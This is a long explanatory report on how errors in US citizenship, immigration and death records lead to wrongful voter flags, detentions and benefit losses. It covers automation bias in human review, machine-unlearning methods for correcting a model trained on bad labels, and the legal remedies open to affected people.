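A worker who contests the mismatch has eight federal working days to contact the Social Security Administration or DHS. The employer may not dismiss or suspend the worker over the mismatch while the case is open, but a worker who does not contest it can lose the job. The worker only has to start the process within the eight days, whereas the Texas voters had to find and deliver their documents within 30 days.

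The best-known error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The research company Westat evaluated the programme for the government. Its 2007 report, *Findings of the Web Basic Pilot Evaluation*, estimated that 0.1 per cent of US-born workers who were entitled to work initially received a mismatch, compared with almost 10 per cent of naturalised and other foreign-born citizens. Outdated Social Security records were a major cause.

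USCIS responded by searching more files before it issued a mismatch, adding naturalisation records in 2008 and passport records in 2009. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012), Westat estimated that the rate of wrong mismatches among all authorised workers fell from 0.7 per cent in the 2005 fiscal year to 0.3 per cent in 2009. This average is not comparable with the earlier figure for foreign-born citizens, and neither figure shows how the system performs today.

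Allowing workers to contest a mismatch did not remove every error. Westat estimated that about 6 per cent of E-Verify's final rejections in 2009 were of people who were entitled to work. Some workers never contest a mismatch because their employer does not tell them about it or they do not understand the notice. In an evaluation published in 2009, Westat also estimated that E-Verify cleared about half of the unauthorised workers it checked, largely because they used other people's identities.

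An employer can resolve a flag more easily than an election office can, because the worker is present and has just shown documents, which may include an immigration number. A county checking its voter roll usually has neither the person nor the documents at hand, so it has more reason to search other files before asking a voter for anything.

### Arrests based on database and face matches

People wrongly identified during immigration enforcement may have no chance to respond before they are detained. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the branch of DHS that makes arrests inside the country, often finds people through jails. It sends the jail a detainer, a request to hold someone for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise be released. In 2012, ICE issued a detainer against Gerardo Gonzalez, a US citizen born in California, while he was in jail in Los Angeles. A database entry had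 wrongly listed his birthplace as Mexico.

In *Gonzalez v. ICE*, a federal trial judge in California ruled in 2019 that the databases ICE searched were too unreliable to justify detainers on their own, and barred ICE from issuing detainers from its California centre solely on the basis of those searches. ICE had issued 12,797 detainers from the centre between May 2015 and February 2016, and later lifted 771 because the person was a citizen or otherwise not deportable. Of these, 42 were for citizens, about 0.3 per cent of all the detainers, but that figure includes only errors that ICE discovered.

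The federal appeals court for the western states reversed that order in 2020. It held that the trial judge had not made the necessary findings about how reliable the databases were when ICE used them together. It also held that officers can rely on a database even if it was not designed for deciding who is deportable. But it ruled that people held on detainers are entitled to have a neutral decision-maker promptly review the grounds. ICE could therefore continue to use the databases, and the review could catch errors after an arrest.

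ICE's data show that such errors can lead to deportation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the data in *Immigration Enforcement* (2021). From October 2014 to March 2020, ICE arrested 674 people whom its records identified as potential US citizens, detained 121 and deported 70. Some of them may not have been citizens. The auditors also found that ICE did not consistently record its citizenship investigations, so there may have been other cases.

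Since 2025, immigration officers have also used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photo of someone's face with images in government databases. It can return a name, birth date and immigration information within seconds. The news site 404 Media reported in October 2025 that, according to Congressman Bennie Thompson, ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had told his committee that an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate.

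Such a policy would give priority to the weaker evidence. Even when the app finds the right person's record, the status in it may be outdated. The app can also match someone to the wrong record. In January 2026, 404 Media reported an officer's testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same woman during an operation in Oregon.

Searching a large collection of photographs increases this risk. If a person is not in a collection of 200 million images, and each image has a one in a billion chance of wrongly matching them, a search will return at least one wrong match about 18 per cent of the time.

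The app has legitimate uses. Officers sometimes need to identify people who have no papers or give a false name, and a correct match could quickly clear a citizen. An officer who treats the result as a lead can ask for documents or call an office that holds the full file before making an arrest.

*We Found That More Than 170 U.S. Citizens Have Been Held by Immigration Agents* (ProPublica, 2025) identified more than 50 citizens whom agents held after questioning their citizenship. Most of the others were accused of assaulting or obstructing officers. The investigation does not show how many cases involved an app or a faulty record, so the total is not an error rate for either. DHS denied that its operations led to the arrest of citizens.

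### Whether human reviewers catch a wrong result

Agencies often respond to concerns about errors by promising human review. Experiments suggest that this review can fail even when the reviewer is trained. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn, Schmid and Kemp (2015) asked people to decide whether a photograph showed the same person as any of its eight closest matches from a passport database. Participants got more than half of the decisions about adult faces wrong, and passport officers who used such software at work did no better than students. Specialist face examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

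In mammography, experience reduced the errors radiologists made when an automated suggestion was wrong, but did not eliminate them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

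People can follow a wrong result even when the correct evidence is in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with reliable instruments and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, the students followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time. They later found that people made fewer such errors if they had to account for the accuracy of their decisions.

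Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that participants in the Netherlands were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. A clerk may therefore defer as readily to a list that state officials prepared by hand as to one generated by a computer. None of these experiments tested officials deciding real citizenship cases, so they show how reviews can fail but not how often election offices make errors.

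A reviewer needs evidence from outside the record that led to the flag. In Boone County, the clerk found that one flagged man's registration form had the initials of a member of her staff, who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. An office can reduce the influence of the automated result by having a second person examine such evidence without knowing whether SAVE flagged the voter. This works only if the cases include some voters whom SAVE did not flag.

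Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to reject a result. If each search takes 30 minutes, a list of 97 voters takes about 49 hours, which a small office may not have just before an election. The St Louis board was able to refuse to suspend voters because its attorney supported it. The Denton County administrator, however, removed people he suspected were citizens. An office could let a clerk close a case alone after finding proof of citizenship, and require a second signature only to cancel a registration.

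An agency can test its reviewers by including cases whose answers it already knows, such as citizens with outdated Social Security codes. It should also check how often reviewers overrule the system. If 22 per cent of flags are wrong, a random group of 20 has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing no citizens, so an office that upholds all 20 has almost certainly missed at least one citizen.

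## Correcting an error in the record, its copies and the model

A county that restores a wrongly cancelled registration has corrected only its own voter roll. The Social Security file may still have the old noncitizen code, other offices may hold copies of the SAVE result, and a model trained on the file will have learned from the wrong code. The file is the easiest to correct, because one agency is responsible for it and one document can be enough proof. Copies are harder to correct because the agency may not know who has them. A trained model is harder still, because it usually has no separate entry for each person, so a clerk can't simply change one.

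### Changing the record itself

A naturalised citizen can ask the Social Security Administration to update her citizenship code by showing it her certificate. An election office cannot make the change for her, even if it has a copy of the certificate. People whom the agency has wrongly recorded as dead follow a similar procedure. The agency tells them to contact their local office and bring at least one current, original identity document, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SSA Pushes Back on Claims of Widespread Death Record Fraud*.

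Sometimes two agencies disagree about a person and neither can change the other's file. In April 2026 the Texas secretary of state, Jane Nelson, wrote to USCIS that counties had obtained citizenship documents from voters whom SAVE had identified as noncitizens. She added that the state's own driving licence records were also sometimes wrong about citizenship, Votebeat and The Texas Tribune report.

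The safest way to settle such a conflict is to check with the office that issued the source document, such as USCIS for a naturalisation certificate or a state registry for a birth certificate. Trusting the newest entry is riskier, because a clerk may have recently copied an old status into a new file. The relevant date is the one on which the status was true. People gain citizenship far more often than they lose it, so a naturalisation in 2015 outweighs a green card from 2012, even if a clerk entered the green card last.

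An agency can also correct many records at once. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) explains that the agency used SAVE data to fill in 25 million missing citizenship entries. The agency was also correcting 8.5 million records with the wrong citizenship status, about 2 per cent of its nearly 390 million records. If many of these belong to naturalised citizens, the corrections could prevent a large share of SAVE's wrong flags without anyone having to visit an office.

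The exchange of data also creates a loop, because SAVE starts its searches in the Social Security file, and Social Security is now filling that file with data from SAVE. Suppose DHS has wrongly merged a native-born woman's record with an immigrant's, and her citizenship field at Social Security is blank. If Social Security copies the immigrant's status into that field, the next check will find the same wrong answer in both places, and it will look as if two agencies agree even though one copied the other. A wrong "citizen" code would be even harder to notice, since SAVE stops searching when it finds a "citizen" code.

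Even within one agency, files can remain inconsistent for years. The Social Security Administration set up a central system for death information and a project to fill in missing deaths among its beneficiaries, but its inspector general found 595,514 records still uncorrected (SSA OIG, 2022).

### How a wrong death entry spreads

The Social Security Administration recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found that 12,504 of the entries were wrong, about 34 a day. SSA OIG's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) puts the error rate at 0.22 per cent. The agency's earlier *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025) put it at less than a third of 1 per cent of the more than three million deaths reported each year.

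The 2025 total is so much higher than usual that it probably includes many older deaths added during the clean-up. If nearly all the mistakes came from about three million new reports, the error rate for those reports would be closer to 0.4 per cent. Both rates leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

Some errors start with a genuine death report, when a technician types the wrong Social Security number. Others start with a false report, which may come from a relative, a bank or another agency. Either way, the entry goes into the Numident and from there into the Death Master File, which the Social Security Administration shares with other federal bodies and outside organisations. They compare it with their own records to prevent fraud, which is reasonable because impostors can exploit a dead person's number.

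When a living person is wrongly recorded as dead, banks may close their accounts, lenders may refuse them credit, their tax refunds may arrive late and they may have difficulty finding a job. An Atlanta woman recovering from heart failure lost her benefits and ran up tens of thousands of dollars in medical bills, according to WSOC TV's *Woman loses benefits after Social Security mistakenly declares her dead* (2026).

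When the agency accepts that someone is alive, it updates its payment records and deletes the death from the Numident, which also removes it from the Death Master File. It then gives the person a letter to show to creditors, mortgage companies, doctors and other agencies. The person has to notify everyone who acted on the mistake. A bank that copied the file in March and closed the person's account in April may not notice that the name is missing from the version it receives in May.

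SSA OIG checked a random sample of 175 of the 24,219 beneficiaries who had at least one wrong death entry between 2020 and 2024. SSA staff had followed the rules in 95 cases. In 78 others, they had not properly documented why they had recorded or removed the death, including 61 in which they had not created the required record at all. In the last two, they had not updated the payment records to restore the person's benefits. At the rate of two in 175, about 280 of the 24,219 beneficiaries would have had this payment problem, although the sample is consistent with anything from a few dozen to about 1,000.

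When the explanation is missing, a clerk who receives the same false report again may enter the death a second time. A clerk who can see that a bank once confused two customers has reason to question that bank's next report. Without explanations, the agency also cannot tell which sources cause the most mistakes. The auditors attributed the missing explanations partly to the policy staff followed for people wrongly listed as dead, which did not direct them to the separate procedure that required the documentation.

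### The living immigrants listed as dead in 2025

In April 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA) deliberately recorded living people as dead. It added 6,231 immigrants to its death records on the orders of Leland Dudek, then its acting commissioner, according to SSA OIG (2025). DHS had reported that they were no longer in the country lawfully because their parole, a temporary permission to stay, had ended. Sources told CBS News that SSA had entered false dates of death and renamed its death file the "ineligible master file".

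The government has a legitimate interest in telling employers when someone's permission to work has ended, but recording a false date of death is a bad way to do it. A bank or hospital that receives the date cannot tell it from a real one and will treat the person as dead for every purpose.

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* reports that nearly three dozen of these immigrants had their records restored within about two weeks by proving at Social Security offices that they were alive. They were about one in 180 of those listed as dead.

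Requiring people to appear in person makes it harder for an impostor to revive a dead person's number, but it doesn't help someone who is afraid to go. In June 2026 Jeremiah Schofield, a former executive at the agency, alleged that DHS had sent a second list of 2.7 million people to be marked as dead. He said a member of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had acknowledged that the aim was to make these people leave the country or have ICE detain them when they came to an office for help. To Schofield's knowledge, the agency had not marked them as dead by October 2025. Blumenthal and Warren (2026), two senators who publicised the disclosure, describe its source as a career official with more than 25 years' experience.

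The agency removed the original group's death entries in early June 2025. Later that month it added an indicator to their records, which means that the number may have been properly issued but its holder has no current immigration status. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, The New York Times reported that the system banks use to check Social Security numbers now listed these people as "unverified". Unlike the death entries, the indicator records what DHS believed about them. But it can still cause them trouble with banks, and if one of these people later gains legal status, somebody has to remember to remove it.

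### Correcting SAVE results that states already had

In early November 2025 a USCIS official wrote to Missouri and four other states that SAVE had identified some citizens as noncitizens, and attached amended results. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained the emails. Missouri had submitted only about 6,000 voters whom it had reason to doubt. It used the amended results for the lists it sent to counties that month, but those lists still included hundreds of citizens.

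Weeks later, a Missouri official asked why SAVE now listed a voter as a citizen after listing the same person as a noncitizen in October. USCIS replied that DHS had gained access to passport data between the two searches. The state sent its counties the much shorter lists in January. It had already removed a St Louis woman, who had naturalised in 2019, from the first list when she learned from a reporter that she had been on it.

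In her April 2026 letter, Nelson asked USCIS to notify her office in Texas if it could "confirm the citizenship of any individuals previously identified as non-citizens". Her office had received no reply by July, when Votebeat and The Texas Tribune reported on the letter.

During its earlier attempt in 2019, Texas corrected its list of 95,000 people by telephone. Officials called at least five large counties to say that some people should not be on it, mainly because they had registered at driving licence offices, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas quietly informs counties that some of the 95,000 voters flagged* (2019). Harris County, which had received 29,822 names, began marking a "substantial number" of them as citizens. A call is quick, but a county also needs a written list to check that it has cleared everyone.

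Stopping a system does not correct its earlier results. A court blocked the new version of SAVE in June 2026, but the ruling did not affect investigations of the roughly 24,000 voters the system had already flagged, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Legal ruling blocking Trump hunt for noncitizen voters may not help those* (2026). Most Texas counties had finished their investigations by then. Chris McGinn, head of the county election officials' association, estimated that smaller counties had removed 75 to 80 per cent of the people on their lists for not replying, and said most counties had "kind of wiped their hands of it". A month later, the state told counties to reopen some of those cases and reinstate the voters.

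### Why correcting one label hardly changes a model

In the example of 1,000 foreign-born voters, 198 citizens have a wrong "noncitizen" label and 10 people have a correct one, so the model learns a risk of 20.8 per cent. Suppose one of the 198 gets her record corrected. Her score stays the same unless the agency retrains the model. Retraining on the remaining 207 "noncitizen" labels lowers the risk to 20.7 per cent, and she gets that score too, because the model's only information about her is that she was born abroad. An agency that flags everyone above 10 per cent will flag her again. It would have to correct 108 labels, including hers, to bring the score down to 10 per cent.

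The woman could instead ask the agency to delete her record from the training data. The model would then learn from 207 "noncitizen" labels among 999 voters, which is also 20.7 per cent. The table compares the two remedies as the agency finds more of the wrong labels.

| Wrong labels found | Learned risk if the agency corrects them | Learned risk if it deletes those records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 20.7% |
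| 20 (about 10%) | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| 99 (50%) | 10.9% | 12.1% |
| 158 (about 80%) | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 198 (all) | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Correcting records works slightly better than deleting them because it keeps the citizens in the data. Deletion can also make the model worse. If 100 citizens with correct labels asked the agency to delete their records, the learned risk would rise to 23.1 per cent (208 of 900).

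Deleting a person's data from a model protects their privacy by removing their contribution, but the model's predictions can stay almost the same even when the deletion fully succeeds. Someone with a wrong flag needs a change in the pattern the model learned from everyone with a similar record.

### Retraining and machine unlearning

The simplest way to correct a model is to clean the data and retrain the model from scratch. This may take minutes for a scoring model with a few dozen inputs, but retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to remove the influence of particular examples, an approach known as machine unlearning.

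In one approach, SISA, the developer prepares for corrections before training starts. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' answers. Each model receives its data in stages, and the developer saves a copy after each stage. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose data included it, starting from the last copy saved before the stage that introduced it.

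If an agency split the 1,000 voters into ten parts, one correction would require retraining one model out of ten. With 20 corrections scattered at random, it would have to retrain about nine of the ten and would lose most of the saving. SISA also doesn't help with wrong labels that nobody has found. Each part would contain about 20 of them, and all ten models would learn roughly the same false risk.

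Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. Some methods train it a little more on the remaining data, and others push its answers away from the labels of the examples to be forgotten. The usual goal is a model that behaves as if the developer had retrained it without those examples. This goal makes sense for privacy, where the people asking for deletion identify exactly which records to remove.

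An agency with stale records has a harder task, because it typically knows only some of the bad examples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* and tested five methods on it. They damaged collections of small photographs before training models on them. In one test they added a patch of white pixels to some images and gave them all the same wrong label, so that the model learned to associate the patch with that label. In the other they swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, for half of the images in each. They then ran each method with between 10 and 100 per cent of the damaged images identified.

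Retraining without the known bad images did not reduce the effect of the patch until the researchers had identified at least 80 per cent of them, even though only 1 per cent of the training data was bad. For the swapped labels, retraining improved the model steadily as the researchers identified more of the mislabelled images.

A method called selective synaptic dampening removed the effect of the patch when the researchers had identified only 10 per cent of the bad images. It shrinks the model's internal weights that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest. But it failed completely on the swapped labels, and in the patch test it reduced accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points in one collection and 3 in the other. The likely reason for the failure, according to Goel and colleagues, is that the effect of the patch depended heavily on a few weights, while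 the confusion between cats and dogs was spread across many.

Stale citizenship codes are more like the swapped labels than the patch, because a stale code looks just like a correct one. The method that needed the fewest known examples is therefore probably the wrong one for an agency. Retraining also brings steady improvement in the table of 1,000 voters, where finding half of the wrong labels removes about half of the error.

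Correcting a model may be easier when there are only two possible labels. On medical scans labelled as showing cancer or not, a method called Scrub, which pushes the model away from the known wrong labels, also removed the patch's effect with few examples. With only two labels, pushing the model away from the wrong one effectively teaches it the right one. "Citizen" and "noncitizen" are also two labels, but the researchers tested the scans only with the patch, not with swapped labels.

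More recent research defines the problem the same way. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that the task gets harder when a smaller share of the bad examples has been identified, because the rest stay in the data that the method treats as good. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) addresses the case where the developer no longer has the training data. Its method needs only the model and a sample of similarly corrupted examples. It uses task arithmetic, which adds or subtracts the changes that training makes to a model's weights.

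That could suit an agency that bought its model from a contractor or had to destroy the old case files. But a sample of stale records would mostly describe people who were born abroad and naturalised long ago, and subtracting what the model learned from those records might also lower the scores of actual noncitizens with similar backgrounds. The agency would have to test the corrected model on both naturalised citizens and noncitizens.

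For an ordinary scoring model, an agency can often avoid unlearning by checking the labels in a random sample of each group and using the error rates to adjust the risks the model learned. It then does not need to find the other wrong labels.

### Making a correction last

#### Recording where each value came from

An agency can correct copies only if it knows where they are. It should therefore store a short history, called data lineage, with each value: the source document or file, the date the status began, the date somebody recorded it, and every office that has received it. In the loop between SAVE and the Social Security file, this history would show that a newly filled citizenship field came from DHS, so that nobody counts it as separate evidence.

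Old files often have no such history, and reconstructing it for hundreds of millions of records would be very expensive. An agency can still start recording it for new entries and for each value it corrects. The death audit suggests that the habit is hard to establish, since staff skipped a simpler requirement in almost half of the sampled cases.

#### Telling everyone who has a copy

When a value changes, the agency should send the correction to every recipient on the list. The message needs to include the old value, the new one and the date from which the new one applies, so that the recipient can find decisions based on the mistake. If the agency only leaves a name out of the next version of a file, the recipient has to discover the change for itself. The agency should also ask for confirmation, because a correction that a county never reads doesn't help the voter.

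Banks and other private organisations may have passed the data on, and the agency may have no power over them. The Social Security Administration's letter is still useful in those cases. The agency needs to restrict who can see a list of recipients, because it shows which offices have taken an interest in a person.

#### Running old decisions again

USCIS found wrong results in five states by improving its search and applying it to earlier cases. It could recheck earlier cases whenever SAVE gains a new source of data. Rechecking all 28,635 flagged voters would add about as many requests as SAVE normally receives in 40 minutes.

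If a rerun clears a flagged voter, the county would still need to reinstate them, and DHS would need to close any criminal referral based on the old result. A rerun may also show that someone cleared earlier is a noncitizen. That result is legitimate and should get the same careful review as any other flag.

#### Keeping facts out of the model

Developers can avoid retraining a model for each correction by storing facts about individuals in a database and looking them up each time the model is used. For example, a program might fetch an applicant's current citizenship status from the database and give it to a language model that drafts a reply to the applicant's letter.

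Copies of the old value can remain even in this design. The program may keep one temporarily to save time, and a summary that a caseworker stored last month will still contain the old value. The agency can date each summary and mark it as out of date when an entry it draws on changes. For scoring, it can check for proof of citizenship before it runs the model. The woman with the corrected record would then never receive the 20.7 per cent score, although other citizens with stale records still would.

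#### Override lists

An election office can also keep a list of people who have already shown proof of citizenship, so that it does not flag them again. This is the quickest protection for someone whose Social Security file has an old noncitizen code and no DHS number, and it works even if the federal agencies never correct their files.

Such a list can contain the same kinds of errors as any other record. If the office identifies people only by name and birth date, it may clear a noncitizen who shares both with a citizen on the list. A dishonest employee could add a name, so the office should record what proof it saw, who accepted it and when. A list of naturalised citizens is also useful to anyone who wants to target them.

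An override usually applies only in the office that made it. If the woman moves to another county, the new office will flag her again unless the old one passes the information on. Once her own office stops receiving complaints about her, it also has less reason to press Social Security for a correction, so the wrong code can keep causing trouble with employers and benefit offices. An office can avoid some of these problems by reporting each override to the agency that holds the faulty record and keeping the entry open until that agency confirms the change.

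## What a wrongly flagged person can do in the United States

A wrongly flagged person usually has to deal with at least two offices. The county or benefits office that sent the letter can restore a registration or a payment, but only the agency that holds the faulty record can correct it. Answering the letter is more urgent because it has a deadline, but if the record stays wrong, the next check may produce the same flag. People can also go to court, where they are more likely to get a record corrected than to get money for the harm it caused.

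### What to do, in order

| Step | What the person needs | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the notice | Copy of a passport, birth certificate or naturalisation certificate | By the deadline on the notice (30 days in Texas) |
| Find the wrong record | SAVE's exact reply, and copies of the person's own federal records | A phone call for the reply, often weeks or months for the records |
| Update the Social Security file | Form SS-5, proof of identity, and an original certificate or passport | One office visit, with a new card usually arriving within about two weeks |
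| Correct or obtain a certificate from USCIS | Form N-565 to replace or correct one, N-600 to get a first one | Often months |
| Ask for a fresh check | An immigration number, from a green card or certificate | Seconds, or days if an analyst reviews the case |
| Seek reinstatement | Proof of citizenship | Immediate in Texas, varies elsewhere |

Someone who cannot find the documents in time should still reply in writing and keep a dated copy. The reply may not prevent a cancellation in a state that requires proof, but it shows that the person did not ignore the notice. If a criminal investigator calls, the person should speak to a lawyer before answering questions, because a noncitizen who registers to vote may be committing a crime.

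The exact message SAVE returns helps to identify the faulty record. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lists the possible messages. "Unable to Return Record from SSA" suggests that a name, number or birth date does not match. "Immigration Enumerator Required" means that the Social Security file indicates the person may be a noncitizen, and SAVE has no DHS number to search further. "Deceased" indicates a death entry. If the message is "Full SSN Required", the voter may be able to fix the problem by giving the office all nine digits.

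Changing a citizenship code at Social Security is free, but the agency requires original documents and rejects even notarised photocopies. Attempts to change the code do not always succeed. The appeals court opinion that the Department of Justice attached to its Supreme Court application mentions a naturalised voter in Virginia who tried and failed to update the code before the November 2025 elections.

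People who became citizens through a parent may not have a certificate of citizenship. Applying for one on form N-600 cost more than $1,300 under the fees set in 2024, compared with $165 for a first adult passport. Either way, the applicant has to prove the parent's citizenship and the family relationship. A passport is usually enough for the election office, but the holder still has to show it to Social Security to get the old code changed.

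Individuals cannot run a SAVE check on themselves, so they have to ask the office that ran it to repeat it. If a naturalised citizen supplies the immigration number printed on the naturalisation certificate, SAVE can search the immigration files it skipped before, which may clear the voter even if the Social Security code is still wrong.

A voter whose registration has been cancelled should ask the election office to reinstate it instead of registering again, because a new registration can come too late. Federal law lets states close registration up to 30 days before a federal election. One of the Texas citizens in the SAVE lawsuit had to submit new registration forms after the county cancelled her registration. If the office has not acted on the request by election day, the voter can cast a provisional ballot and bring proof of citizenship.

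### Seeing and amending a federal record

The Privacy Act of 1974 gives people the right to see the records federal agencies keep about them and to request corrections. The agency must acknowledge a correction request within 10 working days, then promptly make the change or explain its refusal. The person can appeal within the agency, which normally has 30 working days to decide, and can then sue. The judge considers the matter afresh and can order the agency to amend the record.

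Someone who loses the internal appeal can also file a statement of disagreement. The agency must include that statement whenever it discloses the disputed entry. This could help a person whose citizenship is hard to prove, since later readers would at least see that the entry is disputed.

The Act also generally requires an agency to log its disclosures outside the agency and, after correcting a record, to notify the recipients on that log. If Social Security corrects a citizenship code that it has already sent to DHS, it should therefore tell DHS. But the Act does not require a county that received a SAVE result from DHS to act on the correction.

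Amendment works best for plain facts, such as a birth date or the date of a naturalisation. Courts are reluctant to let people use amendment requests to reopen an agency's legal judgement about who is a citizen. If a federal agency denies a person in the United States a right, such as a passport, on the ground that they are not a national, a separate immigration law lets them ask a court to declare that they are one. A voter cannot use that law to challenge a county's cancellation of their registration, because the denial has to come from a federal agency.

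The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, although a 2015 law extended some of its remedies to citizens of certain allied countries. Most of the 6,231 living immigrants whom Social Security listed as dead in 2025 were probably not covered by the Act, because they had held only temporary permission to stay. A citizen who is still listed as a foreign student may have to prove citizenship before suing over the error. Agencies can exempt some law enforcement files from the access and amendment rules. Almost all of the Act applies only to federal agencies, so it does not cover errors in a county voter roll.

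### The duty of accuracy and why damages are rare

The Privacy Act requires a federal agency to take reasonable care that the records it uses to make decisions about people are accurate (section 552a(e)(5)). The agency must also make reasonable efforts to check a record before sending it to a state or any other recipient that is not a federal agency (section 552a(e)(6)).

People can seek damages for an inaccurate record if it led to a decision against them. They must sue within two years and prove that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, which federal courts in Washington, D.C., interpret as worse than gross negligence. They must also prove "actual damages", which two Supreme Court decisions have made difficult.

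In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), a coal miner applied for lung disease benefits, and the Labor Department put his Social Security number on notices sent to other people. He testified that this had worried him badly. The Privacy Act entitles a successful claimant to at least $1,000, but the Supreme Court held that he could not receive even that minimum without proving some actual damages.

In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that damages under the Privacy Act cover only proven financial loss. A pilot had sued for emotional distress after the Social Security Administration shared his disability records with the transportation department, revealing that he had HIV.

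A citizen who could not vote because of an outdated record but lost no money would receive nothing under the Privacy Act. Someone who lost a day's pay to fetch documents might qualify for the $1,000 minimum and legal fees if the agency acted wilfully. The strongest evidence of wilfulness in the SAVE dispute is probably DHS's internal warning that the Social Security data could produce false results.

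The Department of Justice argues that damages are an adequate remedy for violations of this kind, so courts should not also block a program under general administrative law. This argument has a basis in the statute, which allows court orders only when an agency refuses to give access to a record or amend it. But a voter with no financial loss would receive no damages.

### Extra protection when benefits are at stake

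Congress added rules on computer matching to the Privacy Act in 1988. Before an agency stops or reduces a benefit because of a match between files, it must independently verify the information and notify the person of its findings. The person then has 30 days to reply, unless the benefit programme sets a different period. An agency board can waive the verification for certain narrow kinds of data if it has high confidence in them, but the agency must still notify the person.

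Under these rules, a benefit office that received an old noncitizen code for a widow would have to look into her status before cutting her payments. The rules probably do not help her if the same code reaches an election office, because the law defines a matching programme mainly as one involving federal benefits, debts owed to benefit programmes, or federal staff and payroll records.

DHS's standard SAVE agreement gives voters some protection. According to the Department of Justice, it requires states to obtain additional verification and to provide "notice and hearing or other due process" before removing a voter. But a voter generally cannot sue to enforce an agreement between two governments. If a state treats a 30-day letter as sufficient verification, DHS decides whether to object.

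### The 90-day limit on removing voters

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires states to finish any programme that systematically removes ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. For the election of 3 November 2026, the deadline was 5 August. The 90-day limit is meant to give voters time to notice and correct mistakes.

States and voting rights groups disagree about whether the limit covers noncitizens. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the administration and Republican state officials say the limit does not apply to people who were never eligible to register. They argue that Congress wanted to protect voters, and a noncitizen was never lawfully one. The opposing argument relies on the law's wording. The law covers "any program" of systematic removal, and its listed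 exceptions include deaths and requests from the voter but not noncitizenship.

The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama took the second view in *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), a case about an earlier use of SAVE. In October 2024, however, the Supreme Court let Virginia continue removing suspected noncitizens within the 90 days. The Court gave no reasons, so a state would be taking a risk if it treated the order as settling the question.

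Even under the *Arcia* reading, states may remove people one at a time after an individual investigation. In September 2026 the Supreme Court's majority likewise said that federal law permits individual inquiries during the 90 days. A state that does nothing more than write to each person on a SAVE list has a weak argument that it investigated individually, because a bulk search chose the names and the state removes voters who don't reply.

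The limit only postpones removals, so it does not help a citizen whom a county removes in March. Congress also exempted six states from it, including Wisconsin and Minnesota. A voter who wants to sue must usually notify the state first and allow it 90 days to correct the problem. The wait falls to 20 days if the violation occurred within 120 days of a federal election, and there is no wait if it occurred within 30 days.

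### Due process

The Constitution bars governments from taking away certain rights and benefits without fair procedures. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding whether a procedure is fair: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the current procedure is to cause a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help; and the burden that safeguard would place on the government.

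George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing before the payments stopped. He had been able to reply in writing, and if he won at a later hearing, he would receive the missed payments.

The same test looks more favourable to a wrongly flagged voter. No one can restore a lost vote after an election. Texas already had proof of citizenship for some of its flagged voters, and the six weeks it needed to search its licence files are a modest burden for a state that starts early. A state that offers immediate reinstatement at the polls has a better defence, since most voters with documents could still vote.

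Courts may not use this test in a voting case. Several federal appeals courts prefer to judge election rules by a different test, which compares the burden on voters with the state's reasons for the rule and often favours the state when the burden is light. Due process binds only governments, so it gives a person no claim against a bank or private employer that relied on the wrong record. First-time applicants for a benefit also have a less certain claim than people who already receive it.

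### The lawsuit over SAVE

The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and the privacy group EPIC sued in September 2025 to stop the expanded version of SAVE. In November Judge Sparkle Sooknanan declined to issue an emergency order because the plaintiffs had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. By spring 2026 Texas had cancelled the registrations of some League members, and the judge had much more evidence.

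#### The June 2026 ruling

On 22 June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled the expansion unlawful, mainly on data-sharing grounds, and set it aside. The Social Security Act makes certain Social Security numbers and related records confidential, and the government did not dispute that SAVE disclosed such records. It argued only that the plaintiffs could not sue under that provision and that immigration laws authorised the sharing anyway.

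The court also found that the agencies had shared records without people's consent, which the Privacy Act normally forbids. The Act allows an exception for a "routine use" that is compatible with the reason for collecting the data. The judge held that people had given Social Security their details for work and benefits, and that checking voters was not compatible with those purposes. The government replied that Social Security numbers have long served as all-purpose identifiers, so using one to find the right person's record is compatible with its purpose.

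The timing of the public notices was another problem. The Privacy Act requires agencies to allow 30 days for public comment before they begin a new use of records. DHS launched the new SAVE on 22 May 2025 and published its notice on 31 October, with the changes effective immediately. The government argued that it had since received and considered comments, so the earlier lapse could not justify blocking future use of the system.

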